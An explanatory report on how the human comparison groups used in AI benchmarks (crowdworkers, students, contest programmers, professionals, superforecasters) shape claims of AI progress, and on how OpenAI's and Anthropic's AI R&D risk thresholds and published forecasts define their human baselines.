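# Human Reference Populations in AI Benchmarks: Whether They Represent the Work That Matters for Risk

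## Human baselines, programming contests and AI research work

Developers, researchers and journalists usually describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with people. They may report that a model scores higher than crowdworkers on a reading test, or finishes a software job that takes an engineer an afternoon. These are milestones, meaning claims of AI progress, usually that an AI equals or beats some group of people at some task. A milestone's significance depends on who those people were and what they had to do, but headlines tend to call them just "human" and omit these details.

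In 2026 an OpenAI system won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual programming contest in Tokyo, and solved two problems that none of the twelve human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). But OpenAI did not yet claim to have a system that could run a research project by itself. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, the company had reached its goal of a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue in OpenAI's laboratory, where they worked with agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps using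 tools such as a terminal or a browser. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. By October agents were finishing an estimated 35% of tasks of that length with no intervention, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

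The work that matters for serious risk is AI research and development (AI R&D), which means designing, building, training and testing AI models, including the engineering behind it. An AI that did all of this unaided could speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI writes that it cannot assume safety work would keep pace. This raises the questions of whether the choice of people an AI is compared with changes what a milestone means, and whether skill at programming contests predicts skill at AI R&D.

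### Where a human baseline comes from

A human baseline is the measured performance of a group of people on the same tasks as an AI. The reference population is the kind of people in that group. For a fair comparison, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls for giving people and the AI the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and outside tools.

To establish a human baseline, researchers have to recruit and pay people, set a time limit and decide what counts as success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger efforts, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, most of them from highly ranked universities. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529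 hours. On many of the longer tasks, an attempt counted as a failure if it fell short of a target score. On the two suites of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

Pay affects how hard people work, which affects the baseline. METR asks its contractors to finish as fast as they can, while contest finalists work for prestige and prize money. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* offered a million yen for first place, and 600,000 more if the winner also beat the AI.

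Benchmark reports often leave out most details of how they measured human performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of people, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the test conditions and any differences from the AI's test. Few benchmarks in other fields report nearly this much. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks in which models answer questions about images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

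Four reference populations turn up again and again:

- Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark from 2016, took its human score from crowdworkers' answers.
- Students. The makers of MATH, a 2021 benchmark of competition mathematics, tried their problems on a handful of university students.
- Contest specialists. ALE-Bench, which Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* introduced, uses optimisation problems of the AtCoder kind, so its natural comparison is with people who enter such contests.
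- Working professionals, as in METR's tests.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes another baseline, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is sensible for comparing an AI with people in general, but it sets a very low bar for programming because most adults cannot program.

### What happens in a programming contest

Contest programming means solving short, fully specified algorithm problems under a time limit. An easy problem might be to find the length of the shortest route between two towns on a map of 200,000 towns. The problem statement sets limits on input size, running time and memory, and a server automatically scores each submission by running it on hidden test cases. The obvious program is often correct but far too slow, so most of the difficulty is in finding a faster method, and the rest is in coding it without mistakes.

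Codeforces is the most open of the four main venues. The website holds frequent online rounds for anyone who registers, and each entrant has a rating that rises and falls with their results against other entrants, much as in chess. A Codeforces rating therefore compares an AI with people who like contests enough to keep entering them.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school pupils, who compete alone. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe its rules in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. In 2025 there were six problems over two days, each worth up to 100 points. Each problem is split into subtasks with different input limits, so a program that is too slow for the largest cases still earns some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 times per problem. Roughly the top twelfth of the field gets gold, the next sixth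 silver and the next quarter bronze. An AI at "gold-medal level" has therefore matched the top twelfth of a field of very good teenage programmers, a standard well below first place.

University students enter the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in teams of three that share one computer. At the 2025 World Finals, they had five hours to solve twelve problems, and a problem counted only if the program passed every hidden test. Teams rank by problems solved, and penalty time breaks ties. Each solved problem adds the minutes until its acceptance, plus 20 for every earlier wrong submission. On the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025), St. Petersburg State University came first with eleven problems solved, the last of them in minute 298 of 300. Its acceptance times total 1,278 minutes and its ten rejected submissions add 200, for a penalty of 1,478. The University of Tokyo was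 faster and had fewer rejected submissions, with a penalty of 1,116, but came second because it solved only ten problems.

The AtCoder finals are the narrowest venue. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites the twelve people in each division who collected the most points in its contests the previous year. In the algorithm division, they faced five problems worth between 900 and 2,500 points. They received a verdict on each submission during the contest, with a five-minute penalty for a wrong one. The heuristic division has a single problem over two days, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*. In such problems the best possible solution is out of reach, so contestants look for a good one; a past example concerned moving containers with cranes. Contestants may resubmit every five minutes without penalty and watch a provisional ranking. Afterwards the organisers run each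 person's last valid program on fresh inputs, and those results determine the final ranking.

AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* profiles a small and unusual group of twelve entrants, eleven from Japan and one from Georgia, with contest ratings from 2904 to 3332. Several have competed for years, and one won an IOI gold medal.

### A contest problem beside a working day

Very little of an ordinary job resembles a programming contest problem. The table compares one with typical days in the two occupations that matter most for AI R&D.

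| | Contest problem | Software engineering | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Complete and in writing | Partial; the engineer asks, guesses and revises | Often a hunch that still needs an experiment |
| Feedback | Automatic, usually within minutes | Tests and reviewers the same day, users much later | Training runs of hours to weeks, with results that can mislead |
| Length | Minutes to hours; two days at most | A day is one slice of a project lasting weeks or months | The same, with more dead ends |
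| Existing code | Little or none | A large codebase, mostly by other people | Experimental code on top of shared training systems |
| Context | General technique is enough | How this system works, and why | Also which ideas the team has already tried |
| Teamwork | None, or three people at one computer | Reviews, meetings, handovers | Shared computing power and colleagues' results |
| Judgment of what is worth doing | The organisers have supplied it | Shared with managers and users | A large part of the job |

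Context here means what a person already knows about a particular project, codebase or team before starting a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cites earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with existing code as examples, and notes that most real work draws on them. Contest organisers remove context on purpose because it would give some contestants an unfair advantage.

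The last row of the table may be the most important one for research. OpenAI sorts its agents' work using research group Epoch AI's six phases of AI R&D, which are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. A contest problem exercises part of "build" and arguably some of "design", but not "decide", because the contest supplies the problem. One of the AtCoder finalists, asked about taking up contests, answered, "I wanted to program, but had nothing I wanted to make." At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents produced in August 2026, although share of text output is a crude guide to importance.

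Programming contests still overlap with AI research work, most of all in the heuristic division. Contestants there spend two days improving a program against a provisional score, knowing that unseen inputs will decide the result. A machine-learning engineer does something quite similar when tuning a model on one set of data before a final test on another, which is a reason not to dismiss contests as puzzles.

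Feedback also matters because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) contrasts coding and mathematics with choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the results by hand. They found none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer than those from a year earlier. Contest problems are easy to check, so one would expect AI to become strong at them first, whatever the state of its research skills.

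### Time horizon

METR's main measure puts tasks of very different sizes on one human scale. The time horizon of an AI is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the AI will succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues use tasks that range from picking out a shell script among four file names (3 seconds) to converting data files by inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes) to making a trading simulator thirty times faster (8 hours). For each AI they fit this logistic curve:

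$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\cdot \beta_{\text{agent}}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time people need for the task, taken as the geometric mean of the successful human attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. The fit gives *h*, the AI's time horizon, and *β*, which sets how steeply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

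GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, has a time horizon of about 137 minutes. On a task that takes people 137 minutes, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half. Shorter tasks give a positive number and better odds, by an amount that depends on *β*. Kwa and colleagues found that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than its time horizon. If the ratio for GPT-5 is five, *β* is about 0.86 with natural logarithms, and the curve predicts 80% success at 27 minutes and roughly 25% at eight hours.

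The curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The 137 minutes refer to human working time; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people who were timed started each task without prior context, so METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need far less time.

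METR's reference population consists of working professionals, but its tasks fall somewhere between a contest and a job. Like contest problems, they are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score them.

The time-horizon measure gets less precise as models improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, and by November the best models could finish work that takes a person about a week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

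Some of the uncertainty in METR's time horizons comes from the human baseliners. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that counting failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual baseliners would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which is how long time horizons take to double across successive generations of models, changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the analysis could not test whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, the human times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest, and the doubling time could change too.

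## Which people and which work the risk thresholds and forecasts name

Some AI companies publish safety policies with risk thresholds, which are levels of AI capability at which the company should take stronger precautions. For AI R&D, OpenAI and Anthropic define these thresholds partly by comparing AI with research staff and partly by the pace of progress. Forecasters also choose a group of people to compare AI with when they define the milestones they predict. They choose very different groups, which makes their predicted dates hard to compare.

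### OpenAI's assistant for every researcher

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard.

A model could reach High without being able to do all of an engineer's job. It might be useless at half of the job but so fast at the other half that it saves researchers as much work as an assistant would. The 2024 baseline also matters because researchers now work with AI all day, so a comparison with their current output would count much of the AI's help as human performance.

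At the higher threshold, Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Critical means fully automated AI R&D, and either of two indicators is enough:

- A "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. The definition leaves open whether the agent has to beat a typical research scientist or the best one.
- A speedup, which OpenAI calls the lagging indicator. AI has to bring about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. This pace, with new generations perhaps four weeks apart, has to hold for several months.

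In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect the capabilities of future models. It does not appear to have published a new version since, so the April 2025 wording still stands.

### Anthropic's move from junior researchers to the pace of progress

Anthropic has changed its comparison more than once. It split its AI R&D threshold into two in March 2025, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher who could do the job remotely. The higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency.

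The comparison with a junior researcher soon became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its risk report that month drew on a survey about how people used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

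Later in February Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers could not tell whether this meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant AI progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at AI that can entirely take over, or dramatically speed up, the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers." This version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. For now, Anthropic tests for this threshold only in AI R&D, and it will consider the threshold met in either of two cases.

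The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration test requires an observed or expected doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic measures that doubling against both the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest pace it has seen without them, over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration if it continued.

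Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. The two gains multiply to a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81.

### How much research labor the thresholds imply

Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts with a rate of progress and works out how productive researchers would have to be to reach it.

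Anthropic's illustrative numbers make the argument easy to follow. Suppose computing power still only triples each year. Better algorithms then have to supply the remaining factor of 27 in the 81-fold scaleup. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, this is three years of algorithmic progress in one. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, so tripling their labor would not triple their progress. Cotra assumes that labor *L* and experimental computing power *E* matter about equally:

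$$\text{algorithmic progress per year} \propto L^{1/2}E^{1/2}$$

With *E* unchanged, progress three times as fast requires 3² = 9 times the labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labor keeps rising, and Cotra's very uncertain estimate for late 2026 is about ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. Ten times the labor is better pictured as each researcher getting ten days of work done per calendar day than as ten colleagues for every researcher, because, Cotra warns, ten people get in each other's way.

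OpenAI's thresholds look very far apart on the same assumptions. If an assistant contributes as much labor as a researcher, giving one to every researcher doubles the labor. Algorithms then improve 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress speeds up by only about 20%. For overall progress to be five times as fast, algorithms would need to improve nine times as fast, which takes 81 times the labor. The model is too crude to take the 81 literally, but it puts OpenAI's High threshold well below Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speedup far above it.

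### The people in forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by whether a company would choose AI over human workers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher bar. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point where a company would choose its AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

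Both definitions let an AI's strengths make up for its weaknesses. An AI that was worse than the best researchers at choosing experiments might still be better value if it were fast enough at everything else. Reaching either milestone therefore does not require AI to beat people at each part of research.

The forecasters have struggled to connect the Automated Coder to test results. They first used METR's time horizons to estimate when it would arrive, which required choosing the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut this requirement, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. By August the group wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

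Their preferred method now uses uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with AI help than without it. They take the uplift of software engineers at AI companies, subtract one so that zero means no speedup, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If engineers worked three times as fast with AI, the remainder would be two. After one doubling it would be four, and the engineers would work five times as fast. This measures the engineers' work more directly than a time horizon does, but it depends on knowing how much AI really speeds them up.

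In November all the forecasters in the update expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The forecasters changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared AI with different people across a much broader range of work. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the milestone is AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, in 2047. A 90th-percentile professional is easier to beat than the best researcher in the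 world, but the AI has to do it in every occupation. These forecasts are two decades later than 2027 partly because they are for a different milestone. The gap also reflects different forecasters and different information, since the institute's panel answered in April and May, well before METR's estimate.

Wording alone can move a date even further. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The combined forecast gave even odds that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead, the even-odds date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart. That gap is a good reason to include the definition when quoting a forecast.

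### The comparisons side by side

| Document | Human group | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Mid-career research engineers | Assisting every OpenAI researcher | Equivalent impact, from a 2024 baseline |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | Research scientists | AI research | Superhuman performance |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | None | Producing a new model generation | A fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
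| Anthropic, March 2025, lower threshold | Entry-level researchers | Entry-level AI research | Full automation |
| Anthropic, March 2025, higher threshold | None | Effective scaling | Dramatic acceleration |
| Anthropic, July 2026, replacement test | All its research scientists and engineers | All their work | Full substitution at up to five times the cost |
| Anthropic, July 2026, acceleration test | None | Improving AI capabilities overall | Double the earlier rate |
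| Lifland and colleagues, Automated Coder | The leading AI company's software engineers | Software engineering | The company would sooner lose the engineers than the AI |
| Lifland and colleagues, Superhuman AI Researcher | A team of the world's best researchers | AI research | A company would choose the AI over the team |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professionals | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better performance |
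| AI Impacts | Human workers | Every task, or every occupation | Better and cheaper |

Where these documents name people, they name them by job, mostly jobs in AI research and engineering. None uses contest programmers as its comparison, so an AI cannot cross any of the thresholds just by winning a contest. A win could be evidence that the AI is getting closer to a threshold only if contest skill correlates with skill at the job.

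### Comparing AI with people or measuring the pace

The argument for measuring the pace of AI progress starts from the danger that safety work will fall behind. That danger depends on how fast AI improves, whatever mix of people and AI produces the improvement.

AI can also accelerate R&D well before it replaces anyone. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility of a substantial speedup before full automation, and by November this was no longer hypothetical. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened through Anthropic's share-offering filings. On November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met its AI R&D threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and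 engineers, so a threshold based only on replacement would not have been met.

That is a strong argument for including a rate, but a rate is hard to measure. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement", explained how to compare one release with another or specified how long "several months" is. Anthropic's definition is more careful, but the evidence for its doubling still leaves much room for argument.

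In the autumn of 2026, METR investigated Anthropic with extensive access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of an index that Epoch AI builds from benchmark scores. The result also depends on which models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that only the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders cannot test those models. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible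 interpretations.

Someone also has to decide how much of the speedup is due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues translate into AI making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident its 2025 speedup had begun for reasons other than AI, but thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining it. This judgment also affects the baseline, because a long enough speedup without significant help from AI counts as ordinary progress, and AI would then have to double that faster rate.

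The other objection is that the rate can only be measured late, because a benchmark trend reveals faster research only after that research has produced better models. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of that report that the factor was 1.97, and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. The public argument about whether they had crossed it by July took place in November. On November 2, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

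OpenAI's fivefold speedup would come later still. If "several months" means seven, AI would make 35 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the indicator was met. The LessWrong post gives a similar figure of about three years.

To address the delay, Anthropic counts acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it observes. This let it act in November without waiting for the next models' scores. But a threshold based on expectations is only as reliable as its forecasts, and Anthropic has not published which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

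Comparisons with people could give earlier warning, because a company can test an agent on research tasks before that agent has sped up a whole generation of models. The LessWrong post proposes returning to such a comparison, with developers halting when METR's time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. Outsiders could check this far more easily than a rate of progress inside a company. The weakness is the two-month figure, because nobody has established which time horizon goes with dangerous acceleration. Tests of this kind are also getting harder to use as models improve, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about METR's own evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

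It seems best to keep both the comparison with working researchers, as an early warning, and the rate of progress, as a check on it. The companies have not settled on an answer. Anthropic plans to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI would judge when a model reaches a limit partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, which involves no human baseline.

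## How the same AI result changes with the people it is compared to

Comparing AI with working researchers requires testing working researchers. But Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that benchmark makers more often test people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowdworkers. A hypothetical numerical example shows how much this can matter.

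Suppose a single number measures skill at a task, and skill within each group follows a bell curve. Crowdworkers average 0, students 1 and professionals 2, each with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Contest finalists average 4, with a spread of only 0.5 because they all passed the same hard selection. An AI's position within a group is its skill minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. An AI with a skill of 2.5 is (2.5 − 2)/1 = 0.5 spreads above the average professional, so it outperforms 69% of professionals. Among finalists, the same AI's position is (2.5 − 4)/0.5 = −3, or 3 spreads below average, so it outperforms about one finalist in 740.

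| Group (invented) | Average skill | Spread | Share beaten by an AI at 2.5 | Share beaten by an AI at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0 | 1 | 99.4% | 99.997% |
| Students | 1 | 1 | 93% | 99.9% |
| Professionals | 2 | 1 | 69% | 98% |
| Contest finalists | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |

The developer of the AI at 2.5 could truthfully say that it beats 99% of people or that it loses to almost every serious competitor, depending on who took the test.

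The last column shows that the comparison group also affects how large an improvement looks. Going from 2.5 to 4 is a large improvement, but it barely changes the AI's rank among crowdworkers, because the AI was already ahead of nearly all of them. Among finalists, the same improvement takes the AI from the very bottom to the middle. Comparing with finalists can instead hide early progress. An AI that went from 0 to 2 would overtake half the professionals but still rank at the bottom among finalists.

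The example assumes that only one skill matters, whereas contests and jobs may call on different ones.

### A review of 115 human baselines

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed how researchers collect human baselines. Drawing on measurement theory, which social scientists use to decide whether a test measures what it should, they wrote recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline. They then applied these recommendations, as a checklist, to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, even though developers often use such baselines to claim "super-human" performance.

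*Position*'s summary for lay readers says that most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Many studies tested too few people, and others gave people and AIs effectively different tasks. Romero and colleagues, including Wei, add two more faults from the same review: samples chosen for convenience and scores reported without any measure of uncertainty.

A small sample and a convenient one cause different errors, and neither is visible in a printed score. If five people take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average is uncertain by about 15/√5, or 7 points. Testing 500 similar people would shrink that to less than one point. But if all 500 are crowdworkers, the average measures crowdworkers precisely and is little evidence of how engineers would score.

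### Tests that more than one group took

Some benchmark makers have measured or estimated how well two kinds of people do on the same questions, and the gaps are as large as in the invented example.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Crowdworkers got 34.5% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and the paper estimated that experts would get 89.8%. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model tested, scored 43.9%. By late 2024 the best models were scoring about 90%, according to Romero and colleagues. Whether AI reached "human level" on MMLU in 2020 or in 2024 therefore depends on whether it is compared with crowdworkers or experts.

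The expert figure is also an estimate, since no group of experts sat the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile wherever an exam published one, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exams, and made an educated guess for the rest. Candidates for a licensing exam are a different population from practising doctors. The average over 57 subjects also describes someone in the top 5% of every subject at once, and surely no such person exists. The figure is closer to the score of a group of specialists, each answering questions in their own subject, than to the score of a single expert.

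GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has separate human scores for people inside and outside each question's field. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts, who could search the web. A model scoring 50% would beat the non-experts but not the experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now scores well above both groups, with 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. Sources also differ on the expert score. Romero and colleagues put it at about 70% on the Diamond questions.

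MATH consists of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave 20 of them to six university students, who had an hour and did all calculations by hand. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics solved 8. The others solved 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who solved 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and missed the other two problems only because of small arithmetic errors.

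A newspaper could have called any of these six "a university student", although their scores ran from 40% to 90%. Each score is based on only 20 problems, so it is imprecise, and the PhD student's 40% has a standard error of about 11 points. The best models of 2021 scored 6.9%. Models have long since passed the medallist on problems of this kind, and researchers now look for people to compare them with on much harder ones.

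*Soohak* (2026) is a benchmark meant to test research-level mathematics. Five teams of five people tried 79 of its problems under a time limit. One team consisted of researchers with PhDs in mathematics and computer science. The other four consisted of students, most of whom had medals from mathematics or programming contests. The strongest team was a group of mathematics majors with International Mathematical Olympiad experience. Only one of the models tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved more problems than all five teams combined.

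Surprisingly, the contest-trained students beat the professional researchers on research-level problems. With only one team of each kind, this could be chance, or it could mean that short, timed problems reward contest skill even when their subject matter comes from research. If so, an AI could beat the researchers on this test without being better at their job. Testing several groups is useful partly because their ranking is evidence of what the test measures.

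The label given to a human comparison group can also misrepresent its skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and models at deciding whether "they" in a sentence means one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5%, and those who made no such claim got 69.0%. A small pilot group of local students, who were not native speakers, got 80.8%. An AI that scored 75% would have done better than the self-described experts but worse than the students. The self-described experts probably had no advantage because the recruitment website's category of "English language" expertise did not make people think of linguistics. Listing them as "experts" in a table would have misled readers about what they knew, even though they had ticked that category.

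### Forecasters alone, in crowds and two years ago

People still disagree about which human forecasters AI systems should be compared to. In ForecastBench, people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. Each forecast gets a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

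*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters for its first round in 2024. The public scored 0.121 and the superforecasters 0.096, where lower is better. The best AI, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, level with the public and clearly behind the superforecasters. On questions that came from prediction markets, it was given the crowd's current forecast. The best model without that information scored 0.136.

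The two human groups differed in working conditions as well as talent. Members of the public had one hour to answer 20 questions, while the superforecasters had nine days and, from about halfway through, could read and discuss each other's forecasts. Some of the gap between the public's score of 0.121 and the superforecasters' 0.096 must come from time and teamwork.

"The public" is also a misleading name for a score that belongs to a crowd. Karger and colleagues took the median of an average of 49 people's forecasts for each question, which cancels out individual errors. Suppose three people give an event 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their own scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, but the median forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that an AI level with the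 public's median had therefore probably far surpassed the average person. So the 2024 result was already superhuman compared with a typical individual, but clearly subhuman compared with a group of the best forecasters.

By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the institute last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from those answers, and it acknowledges that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time.

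Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with an old human baseline. The AI systems had two years of new models and better search tools, while the human baseline dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but this objection is harder to dismiss than its other complaint, that the superforecasters worked largely alone. That complaint is only partly true, given the discussion stage.

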